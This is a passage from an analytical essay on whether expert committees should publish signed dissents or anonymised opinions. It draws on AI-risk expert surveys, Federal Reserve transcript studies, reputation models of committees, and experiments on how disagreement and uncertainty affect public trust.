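Cooke and Goossens list conditions that a method must meet to count as scientific. One is that all the data, "including experts' names and assessments", must be open to peer review, so that competent reviewers can reproduce the results. This might seem to require named opinions, but in practice the reviewers see more than the public does. A copy of Wikipedia's article on the method at Knowledge (XXG) describes the usual rules:

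- The published report gives the experts' names and affiliations.
- The experts don't see each other's answers.
- The open literature doesn't link names to answers.
- The analysts keep that link so that the "problem owner", the organisation that needs the advice, can have the work reviewed.

The stated reason for the secrecy is "to encourage candid judgments", but the rules protect an expert only from journalists and colleagues, not from the client. If a ministry commissions the study and also funds the expert's laboratory, she may worry more about the ministry than about journalists. An independent body could instead hold the key that matches names to judgments.

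Cooke's test also gives readers some of the information they would otherwise look for in names. People look up an expert's name mostly to judge how far to trust the answer, and a score on relevant questions shows this more directly than a prize or a job title. In the solvent example, Dr Marsh's answer would get no extra weight for the Nobel Prize, and it would count for less if Marsh scored poorly. But the score helps only if the test questions resemble the real one. This is a serious problem for the largest AI risks, because nobody has a record of correctly predicting an event like human extinction.

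Cooke and Goossens don't require any expert to adopt the combined result as a personal belief, so an expert who disagrees with it doesn't need to write a dissent. Since 2008, outsiders have been able to check how well the combinations work, because Cooke and Goossens released the expert data from studies up to 2006.

### What an average hides

Analysts often combine probabilities with a weighted average:

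P = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that expert i gives, wᵢ is that expert's weight, and the weights add up to 1. With ten experts and equal weights, each wᵢ is 0.1.

Suppose that five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1 per cent and the other five put it at 50 per cent. The average is

P = (5 × 0.1 × 1%) + (5 × 0.1 × 50%) = 25.5%.

If five experts say 1 per cent and five say 50 per cent, the average is 25.5 per cent, a view that none of them holds. The average would be the same if all ten had said 25.5 per cent. A plot with one dot per expert on a scale from 0 to 100 shows the difference. The first group appears as two stacks of five dots, one near the left end and one in the middle, while the second appears as a single stack of ten about a quarter of the way along.

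An official advised by the first group should find out why the experts disagree, because evidence that settled the disagreement could move the estimate a long way in either direction. The second group gives the official no disagreement to investigate, at least about the number.

Reporting the median, the middle answer, doesn't solve the problem. With ten experts, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth lowest answers. In the divided group these are 1 and 50 per cent, so the median, like the average, is 25.5 per cent. If one expert moved from 1 to 50 per cent, the median would jump to 50 per cent, while the average would rise only to 30.4 per cent.

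The combined estimate also depends on the weights. If the five optimists did better on Cooke's test and received 80 per cent of the total weight, it would fall to 10.8 per cent. A reader needs the ten coded answers, not just the final figure, to apply her own weights or decide not to average the answers at all.

### What surveys of AI experts publish

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected responses for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Portfolio explains how AI Impacts found its respondents but names none of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably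 underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

In answer to one question, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3 per cent, but the median was 10, because a minority of very high answers pulled up the average. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for what appears to be the same survey as 1 and 25 per cent, with some answers as high as 100, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

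The previous round, from 2023, had a similar gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2 per cent, from 1,321 answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, plots that round's answers, so other researchers can apparently get the individual answers without the names.

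The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a smaller panel that answers new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first 339 experts by group: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twelve had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI. The institute quotes panelists' reasons under descriptions such as "one expert" or "one mathematician". Readers therefore know that some eminent people took part but can't tell whether they were among the most or least worried.

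The institute publishes medians, ranges and pooled curves that combine all the experts' forecasts. Its ranges are easy to misread because they don't all measure the same thing:

| Question | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | What the range describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment (AI Impacts, December 2024) | 1% | 10% | 25% | Differences between experts |
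| Chance that AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) | 30% | 60% | 81% | Differences between experts |
| Year by which most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, if they do before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | A typical expert's own uncertainty |

The second row is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) and concerns a set of famous mathematical problems. The most doubtful tenth of the experts put the chance at 10 per cent or less, and the most confident tenth put it at 95 per cent or more. The third row is from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times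 the cost. The three dates appear to be the medians of the experts' early, middle and late estimates, so the experts could all have given almost the same three dates, or they could have differed by decades.

Across the panel's first three surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49 per cent. A pooled curve combines the two. Murphy and colleagues publish this breakdown, but readers still need the individual answers to tell whether the experts form two camps.

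Unlike a fresh anonymous survey, a panel with private identities also lets the organisers follow the same people over time. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent of respondents preferred slower AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Researchers may have changed their minds, but the increase could also be because the surveys asked different people different questions.

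The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of 264 experts and skilled forecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in 2025 and again in 2026. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 points. But among all 264, 15 per cent raised their forecast by more than a point and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a point, which the average alone would not show.

### Can readers work out who gave which answer?

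Coding protects experts less in a small field, because some of them have already stated their views in public. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several such statements. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50 per cent, with no timeframe in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

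In a survey of 1,580 people, an answer of 50 per cent doesn't identify anyone. If Irving were on a listed panel of ten and only one coded answer was near 50 per cent, many readers would assume it was his. They could easily be wrong, because the panel's question might specify a date or assume new regulation, and Irving might answer it quite differently. Someone else's opinion would then circulate under his name, and he could correct the mistake only by revealing his own answer.

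Public statements by some experts also weaken the anonymity of those who have said nothing. Suppose readers correctly match eight of the ten panelists to their answers. A guess about either of the remaining two then has a 50 per cent chance of being right, compared with 10 per cent at the start. If readers know that one of them is an optimist, they can probably match both to their answers.

Background details can also reveal who gave an answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports their regions, employers and genders as separate totals. Only nine worked for frontier AI companies and two were based in Africa. Separate totals reveal little, but if a report attached all three details to each coded answer, colleagues might immediately recognise some of the experts. Written reasons can also identify someone, for instance if they include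 an argument that person often makes.

Organisers can reduce these risks by grouping rare categories together, paraphrasing the reasons and giving each expert a new code for every question. But if the codes change, readers can't see whether the experts who expect rapid progress are also the ones who expect disaster. Leaving out the list of participants would protect the experts better, but readers then couldn't check whether the organisers had left out an important school of thought. For a panel of ten well-known people, the organisers should probably tell members before they answer that colleagues may be able to identify them.

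## Does the prospect of being named change what experts say?

Experts who know that outsiders will see their individual opinions tend to prepare more thoroughly, but some also become less willing to disagree. The best evidence for both effects comes from the committee that sets US interest rates, which unexpectedly had to start publishing its discussions in 1993.

Economists who study such committees assume that members want to look competent as well as give good advice. A member who could embarrass herself in public has a reason to read the papers first, which economists call the discipline effect. But she also has a reason to say whatever makes her look competent, which might mean conforming when colleagues disagree with her or posturing when a bold opinion would impress people. Two economic models from 2007 help explain when to expect each.

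### Why a divided committee wants to look united

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a committee whose members want both to reach the right decision and to seem well informed. In a simplified version, two experts judge whether the solvent from the earlier example causes kidney disease. Yes and no are equally likely to be correct. An able expert always judges correctly, and any other expert guesses. Each is able with probability 0.5, and nobody, including the experts themselves, knows who is able. The public can't check the answer, so it can judge the experts only by whether they agree.

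Two able experts always agree. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, so they agree half the time.

| Who is able | Probability | And they agree | And they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Only the first expert | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Only the second expert | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The first expert is able in the top two rows. If the public sees agreement, the probability that she is able is

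(0.25 + 0.125) / 0.625 = 0.6.

If it sees disagreement, the probability is

0.125 / 0.375 = 0.33.

The same figures apply to the second expert. Disagreement hurts both experts equally, because the public can't tell which one was right. Both therefore gain by announcing the same conclusion once they have compared opinions in private. Visser and Swank quote a former vice-chairman of the US central bank who recommended this: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public."

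A divided committee gains less from claiming to agree if the public expects it to do so. When every committee claims to agree, the claim carries no information, and the public goes back to believing that each expert is able with probability 0.5. That is still higher than the 0.33 it would assign if the committee admitted the split, so a divided committee has no reason to admit it.

If every committee had to be honest about whether it was divided, the average expert would lose nothing. Agreement would put 62.5 per cent of experts at 0.6 and disagreement would put the rest at 0.33, for an average of 0.5. Only the divided committees would be worse off. This is an argument for making disclosure compulsory, because divided committees could not then avoid the penalty by keeping quiet.

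Hiding the votes also creates a problem in this model. Suppose the committee declares the solvent harmful only when both experts think it is. A finding of harm then means that they agreed, which gives each a reputation of 0.6. Any other outcome gives each a reputation of about 0.45, because they may have agreed or split. Two experts who disagree can therefore improve their reputations by declaring the solvent harmful. If they care enough about their reputations, they will sometimes do so when the evidence doesn't justify it.

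The size of the penalty depends on the assumption that able experts never make mistakes. If they are right only 80 per cent of the time, the two probabilities become 0.54 after agreement and 0.45 after disagreement, so the gap shrinks from 27 percentage points to 9. On a question so hard that even the best experts do little better than chance, disagreement is almost no evidence about anyone's competence. A well-informed public would therefore penalise disagreement least on the hardest questions, though experts may doubt that the public is well informed.

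Visser and Swank also give both experts the same reputation at the start. Suppose instead that the public thinks one of them is 90 per cent likely to be able, perhaps because of a major prize, while the other is a newcomer at 50 per cent. The same calculation gives:

| | Before | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent expert | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Newcomer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

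When a newcomer openly disagrees with an eminent colleague, the newcomer suffers most of the harm. A rule that names both applies to them equally, but it gives the newcomer a much stronger reason to keep quiet.

### When publishing votes encourages posturing

Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, used a model to compare committees that publish only their decision with committees that publish each member's vote. The model predicts that when votes are secret, members tend to favor the outcome that the committee's rules already favor. If a reform needs more than a simple majority, for example, they vote against it more often. Committees that publish votes are predicted to be more likely to accept reforms.

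The models differ mainly in whether members know their own ability. In Visser and Swank's model they don't, so they agree with one another because it is safer. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, explain that Levy's result applies to members who do know, and that publicity leads such members to take contrarian positions more often. An able expert can risk contradicting the expected answer. Contradiction then starts to look like a sign of ability, which gives less able experts a reason to do the same.

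Suppose everyone on the solvent committee expects a finding of harm. A young researcher who is unsure of her own judgement may vote yes because a lone no would expose her. Dr Marsh, the Nobel laureate, may be tempted to vote no because nobody would notice another yes. If both models are partly right, a published list of dissenters will contain too few newcomers and too many confident people, so readers should be wary of treating it as a sample of the committee's doubts.

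Levy also finds that a secret procedure can work better if the committee uses the right voting rule, so her results don't show that votes should always be public.

### What happened when the Fed published its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets American interest rates. All 19 members, the seven governors based in Washington and the 12 presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, take part in the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one time.

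Staff had taped the meetings of the Federal Reserve's policy committee since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that the recordings were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish those of all future meetings, with a five-year delay. The committee already published its members' votes, but now outsiders could read the discussion too. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

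This accident gave researchers something they rarely have, which is a full record of experts talking when they thought nobody outside would ever read it. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used it to test whether publication made members more reluctant to disagree, and found evidence that it did. Meade had read the transcripts and recorded whether each voting member objected to Greenspan's proposal in the discussion, in the formal vote, or both. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, counted the objections in her data for 32 meetings before the change and 32 after it:

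| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Objections in discussion | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| of which by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| of which by regional presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| Objected in discussion but voted with Greenspan | 27 | 16 | −41% |

Objections in discussion fell from about 15 per cent of opinions before 1993 to 8 per cent afterwards. In both periods, more than half of the members who objected aloud went on to vote with Greenspan (27 of 48 before and 16 of 27 after), so the formal votes understated the disagreement.

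The governors changed the most, and Swank and colleagues think this is because they moved their arguments elsewhere. Greenspan had predicted that publicity would lead to one-on-one talks before the meetings. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, wrote that Greenspan did visit the governors beforehand to explain his views. Greenspan later used the governors' own Monday meeting, which Meyer described as "a serious exchange of ideas". The regional presidents did not attend these discussions. If Swank and colleagues are right, publishing the transcripts moved part of the debate into meetings that were not transcribed. However, Meyer joined after the change, so his account can't show that the private talks were new.

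Dissent may also have fallen because Greenspan became more dominant over the same years, or because monetary policy became less controversial. To check whether policy decisions had become easier, Swank and colleagues counted the meetings at which the committee departed from the direction it had signalled at the previous meeting. They found five before the change and eight after. This suggests that policy had not become more predictable, but it is weak grounds for ruling out other explanations.

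Publicity was clearly not the only reason members appeared united. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes pervasive disagreements among them and attributes their apparent unity to the chair's unusual power. A member who expects to lose to the chair may see little point in a formal dissent, whether or not it would be made public.

### Better prepared but more guarded

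Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings to separate the effect of publicity from other changes. Newcomers have more reason to worry about their reputations, because outsiders know less about them. If publicity matters, newcomers should change more than veterans, whereas a change in the economy should affect both groups.

The study covered the 19 members who were serving when the transcripts came to light, over the four years before and the four years after. Software sorted the words in the transcripts into 40 topics. The study analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members report on the economy after weeks of preparation. In the second, they discuss what to do about interest rates. Greenspan spoke first in the second part, so the others had to react to him.

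The table gives the changes as percentages of the average before publication. The last column shows how much further newcomers moved than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed.

| | Average change, all members | Extra change among newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| **Discussion of the economy** | | |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +48% |
| Share of speech about data | No clear change | +24% |
| **Discussion of interest rates** | | |
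| Words spoken | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |
| Estimated chance of not objecting to Greenspan's proposal | No clear change | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more. They cited more figures and, in the discussion of the economy, raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans. But when responding to Greenspan, they asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower set of topics. They made longer, more scripted contributions and took less part in the back-and-forth. When Hansen and colleagues reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found no similar pattern, so the shift was probably not already under way.

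The last row of the table is weaker evidence than the fall in questions. Hansen and colleagues used a model trained on Meade's records to estimate the chance of an objection from the topics a member talked about. When they used her records directly, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Their estimate also shows no clear drop in objections across all members, unlike the simple counts. It is safer to conclude that publication made newcomers less engaged than that it stopped them from objecting.

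Hansen and colleagues then asked whether the extra preparation outweighed the lost discussion. They counted a member as influential if other members later talked about topics the member had raised. By this measure, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent, depending on how topics were compared. The researchers concluded that the benefit of publicity was at least as large as the harm.

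By this measure, a newcomer who simply echoed Greenspan's favourite topics would also look influential if Greenspan came back to them at the next meeting. A second version is less prone to this error because it compares what newcomers said in their prepared remarks on the economy with what the whole committee discussed later that day. It shows a rise of 2 to 7 per cent. Neither version tests whether the committee set better interest rates, and Hansen and colleagues don't claim that it did.

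They recommend something like the Bank of England's arrangement. Its monetary policy committee spends one day in open-ended debate and a second day reading out prepared explanations of each member's position. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Members can think aloud in private but still have to defend their conclusions on the public record. The US National Academies' procedure is structured similarly, with committees deliberating in private and dissenters then explaining themselves in print.

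### Laboratory experiments

Researchers can't tell how able FOMC members were, but in a laboratory they can set each member's ability themselves. Renes and Visser (2024) report in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* that a 2018 experiment by Fehrler and Hughes found that transparency led to worse decisions. Members exchanged information less freely and became unwilling to change their minds. This fits the newcomers' behaviour at the Fed. Counts of dissent miss this harm, because a member who sticks to her first opinion in public may add to the recorded disagreement while making the group's judgement worse.

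Renes and Visser ran an experiment to test the model that Visser had developed with Swank. Most of the 282 participants were economics or business students. Pairs of participants decided whether to take on a risky project, and each member received a private hint that was either reliable or worthless. Other participants, acting as evaluators, then estimated how likely each member's hint was to be reliable. Some pairs earned more if the evaluators rated them highly. In half the set-ups, members could also tell the evaluators how confident they were in the decision.

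The model did only moderately well:

- Evaluators gave higher ratings to pairs that took on the project, as it predicts.
- Pairs whose pay depended on the ratings should have taken on more projects after receiving conflicting hints. They did so no more often than the other pairs.
- Members who wanted good ratings should have expressed the same confidence whatever their hints said. About half of them let the hints affect what they told the evaluators.

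Evaluators learned much more about members' ability when they saw these statements as well as the decision. In an earlier version of the paper, Renes and Visser (2018) reported only limited evidence that members deliberately formed a united front. In the published version, they call the united front plausible but note that it doesn't strictly follow from the theory.

People may therefore be more honest than the model assumes. But the participants earned about €21 on average and then left, so a low rating did them very little harm. It would matter more to a scientist who expects to meet the same colleagues for the next thirty years.

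### How far this applies to scientists

The basic incentive in Visser and Swank's model seems to apply to scientists too, because they also want colleagues to think them competent, and the public often can't check an assessment for decades. The finding that newcomers react most also seems to apply, because younger researchers depend on senior ones for jobs, references and favourable reviews. At the FDA, temporary members were also more likely than regular members to follow earlier votes.

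Other parts of the Fed's experience are more specific to central banks. Few scientific committees have a chair as powerful as Greenspan. A regional president's career can also depend on the people he opposes. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young president with "a family to feed" tends to be more moderate in opposing the governors. Members of a scientific committee usually have jobs elsewhere, and science often rewards a well-argued disagreement. Many experts have also published their views before they join, so their colleagues learn little new when they are named as dissenters, and being named should affect their candour less.

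Named scientists seem quite willing to disagree at the FDA. Its committees vote by name in public, yet most of their simultaneous votes were split. Visser and Swank cite figures showing that dissents made up 8 per cent of all FOMC votes between 1966 and 1996. The comparison is rough, because the FDA picks hard cases and one dissenter is enough to break unanimity. Even so, it is hard to believe from this comparison that names alone silence experts. FDA advisers also have less need than FOMC members to show a united front, because the agency makes the decision.

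The Fed study also doesn't directly test the effect of a signed dissent. It is about publishing a whole discussion, including half-formed ideas, whereas a dissent contains a considered conclusion. A dissent should benefit more from preparation than from spontaneity, so the Fed results are more encouraging for publishing signed conclusions than for publishing transcripts.

Privacy doesn't guarantee candour either. Visser and Swank retell the case of Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who advised President Kennedy and had doubts about the 1961 plan to invade Cuba. The White House meetings were secret, but he hesitated to object because he feared it would seem presumptuous for a professor to challenge the heads of major government institutions. A committee that wants honest opinions from its junior members may therefore need to collect them separately before the discussion, even if it publishes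 no names.

### The personal cost of being named

In the models, the only harm from speaking openly is a damaged reputation, but named experts can also face abuse. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19. About 15 per cent reported death threats, and 22 per cent reported threats of physical or sexual violence. The scientists who were attacked most often were the most likely to say that the experience had greatly affected their willingness to talk to the media.

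The scientists surveyed were not chosen at random, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. They had also given interviews or posted on social media during a pandemic, which exposes a person much more than a name in the appendix of a technical report. The survey therefore shows that scientists who work on a controversial subject face real danger, but it doesn't measure how much signing a dissent adds to that danger.

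Naming the minority usually reveals who was in the majority too, and on a divisive question either side may attract abuse. Dissenters are easier to single out because there are fewer of them, as the two in the fuel-economy dispute found.

We can learn little about this danger from the Fed's experience, because no one could read what a member had said until five years later. Scientific assessments normally name their dissenters on the day of publication, when public anger is likely to be greatest. A delay would offer some protection, but it would also keep the names from officials when they make the decision. Coded opinions avoid that problem, since officials get the substance of each view immediately and strangers can't easily tell whom to threaten.

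Abuse can also affect who speaks. A tenured professor with a supportive university can ignore hostile messages more easily than a researcher on a temporary contract, and an experienced campaigner may be used to them. If only such people are willing to sign, the published dissents will reflect who can bear the attention as well as who has the strongest objections.

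## Does visible dissent lower an assessment's authority?

Visible dissent makes readers think experts agree less. It sometimes makes them slightly less willing to believe a finding or support a policy based on it, but experiments show little or no average effect on trust in the people who report the finding. Most of this evidence comes from short texts and news articles about climate change, health or economics, and none comes from full assessments of AI.

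### Four outcomes that can change separately

Suppose that a trade union official reads that seven members of the solvent committee think workplace exposure causes kidney disease and three don't. Researchers could ask her about four things:

- Belief in the finding: does the solvent cause kidney disease?
- Perceived agreement: how far do the experts agree?
- Trust in the authors: are the committee's members honest and competent?
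- Support for policy: should the government restrict the solvent?

Visible dissent can affect a reader's judgments in different ways. If she had assumed that all ten committee members agreed, learning that only seven did should lower her estimate of their agreement and probably her confidence in the finding. But she may trust the committee more for admitting the split. She may also want a restriction anyway, because seven experts out of ten are enough for her when workers' health is at stake.

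Perceived authority covers belief, trust and acceptance of decisions. Perceived agreement can affect all three, but a fall in perceived agreement isn't itself a loss of authority. If readers mistakenly thought the committee was unanimous, the dissent corrects them. Publishing it does harm only if readers end up with less accurate beliefs than before, for example by wrongly concluding that the committee was evenly split.

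### Disagreement compared with other kinds of uncertainty

People who favour openness often point to studies in which scientists admitted uncertainty and lost no credibility. Whether those studies apply to dissent depends on what the scientists admitted. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 68 experiments with a total of 38,947 participants and sorted them by the kind of uncertainty that readers saw:

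- a known gap in knowledge ("more research is still needed")
- imprecision expressed as a range or probability ("7–15 cm")
- the general possibility that future research will change the picture
- disagreement among experts or conflict in the evidence.

Most of the negative effects in the review came from experiments on disagreement, none of which found a positive effect. Ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or no effect. A committee therefore can't assume that readers will react as well to a signed dissent as they do to a range or a probability.

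This kind of review shows the direction of the effects but not their size. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, estimated the size by pooling 71 studies with 62,895 participants. They used a standard measure, d, which is the difference between the average answers of two groups divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the answers:

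d = (average with uncertainty − average without) / standard deviation

| Outcome | Disagreement | Gaps and limits in knowledge | Numerical imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.41 | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Credibility | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.09 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Attitudes and beliefs | −0.12 | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.15 |
| Intention to act on the message | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |

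An effect of −0.12 is small. If we picked at random one reader who had seen the disagreement and one who hadn't, the first would have the less favourable attitude about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if disagreement made no difference. Readers clearly notice disagreement, since it raises perceived uncertainty more than the other two types do, but most of that effect doesn't carry over to their opinion of the scientists. A small loss of credibility is still possible, because the plausible range for that estimate runs from −0.19 to +0.02.

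The two reviews don't fully agree. Guo and colleagues excluded studies that didn't report enough statistics and included newer experiments, some of which found that presenting opposing scientific views improved credibility or attitudes. The earlier review's "never positive" result is therefore probably too strong, although the average effect of disagreement still looks slightly negative.

The effect of dissent also depends on the subject. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans. A phrase such as "although some scientists disagree" had a negative effect for climate change but not for genetically modified food. It would be unsafe to apply a result about climate change directly to AI.

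### When only a few scientists dissent

Most National Academies dissents come from one or two members, so it matters how readers react to a small minority. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran a survey experiment that varied scientists' level of certainty. They found that even modest dissent reduced support for environmental policy, and that the reduction didn't depend on respondents' socioeconomic background. If this also applies to committees, a single dissenter could reduce public support for a report more than one vote in sixteen would justify.

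McCright (2013) found a similar link in a nationally representative American survey from March 2012. People who thought scientists agreed about global warming were more likely to support government action on it. But political orientation influenced both perceived agreement and support for action. Someone who dislikes regulation may prefer to think that scientists are divided, so this correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment.

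Researchers have also tested the effect of telling people that scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* covered more than 10,000 people. Those who read about the consensus estimated it much more accurately afterwards. Their own beliefs and level of worry shifted slightly, but the messages did not directly increase support for public action.

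This seems to conflict with Aklin and Urpelainen's result, because if a little dissent lowers support, evidence of agreement should raise it. One possible explanation is that many people already knew about the climate consensus. The messages worked best on people less familiar with them. News of a dissent might have more effect because it is less expected. Another possibility is that support for policy depends mostly on costs and politics, and only slightly on perceived agreement.

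### One expert from each side

Journalists who cover a divided committee often quote one member from each side. Critics call this false balance when nearly all the experts agree. Printing the number of members on each side should solve the problem, because readers can then see that one of the quoted views has almost no support.

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether visible dissent lowers an assessment's authority. He recruited 402 Americans online and showed each of them one of four statements that a panel of leading economists had voted on, along with the true vote percentages. Some participants also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed with the statement and one from an economist who disagreed.

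Participants then estimated the chance that two economists picked at random from the panel would hold the same opinion. The percentages they had just seen were enough to work this out. For the carbon tax, the chance is about

0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² = 0.87.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two economists share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than measures such as fuel-economy standards | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
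| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

Koehler combined this estimate with two other measures of perceived agreement. On the top two statements, people who had read the comments perceived much less agreement than people who had seen only the percentages. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On the bottom two statements, where the panel was divided, the comments made little difference.

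This is a distortion because both groups had the same count and the comments added nothing about how many economists were on each side. However, when Koehler analysed his three measures separately, one of them, a prediction of how 20 more economists would vote, showed no statistically significant distortion.

In his earlier experiments, participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked a film and estimated its overall score. Also showing them the best and the worst review made it harder for them to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was largest when they had to rate each review and so couldn't skip it (d = 0.59, compared with 0.29 and 0.35). People who watch a television interview with a dissenter can't easily skip the dissent either, so the effect may be stronger outside the laboratory.

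Koehler suggested several explanations but did not test them against each other. Readers may not account for how the comments were chosen. In an older study, people who saw an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of guards in general, even when they knew he was unusually cruel. Readers may also take two opposing comments to represent two equal camps, or the conflict itself may make them unsure.

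In the 2011 report on women's health services, the reply to Lo Sasso's dissent made the fifteen-to-one split clear, but Koehler's results suggest that the count alone may not stop readers from giving the two documents similar weight.

Giving the majority view more prominence can reduce the distortion. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, a statement emphasising the broad consensus on climate change led readers to give less weight to people who deny it. Koehler describes research on vaccines and autism in which the true count worked better alongside a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority. He also found that people were readier to base policy on the experts' view when the comment supporting the statement came first. A committee could therefore present the majority's reasons as vividly as the dissenter's, and print them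 first. It could also print statements in proportion to the vote, but few people would read 15 majority statements alongside a single dissent.

The results for the divided questions are more encouraging for open disagreement. If a committee splits five to five, quoting both sides probably won't make it look much more divided than it is. Surveys of AI researchers show a wide spread of opinion on the risk of human extinction, so reporting dissent on that question may not much reduce the agreement readers perceive. Applying these results to AI risk extrapolates from economics, and readers might react differently to a more frightening subject.

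### Giving a range instead of a dissent

A report can give a range of estimates instead of describing a disagreement. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested how people react to ranges. In one experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives their average ratings.

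| | Figure only | Figure and range | Figure and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range did not statistically significantly change trust in the number or its source, while the vague sentence reduced both. Across four experiments with 4,249 people, ranges slightly reduced trust in the number (d = −0.15) but not in its source (d = −0.03). Explicit verbal statements reduced trust in both the number (d = −0.55) and its source (d = −0.21).

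The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, using an article which reported that unemployment had risen to 3.9 per cent. Some readers also saw that the true figure was between 3.7 and 4.1 per cent. Among the 1,531 participants, those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain but trusted it, and the statisticians behind it, about as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) largely confirmed the earlier results with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Showing a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source.

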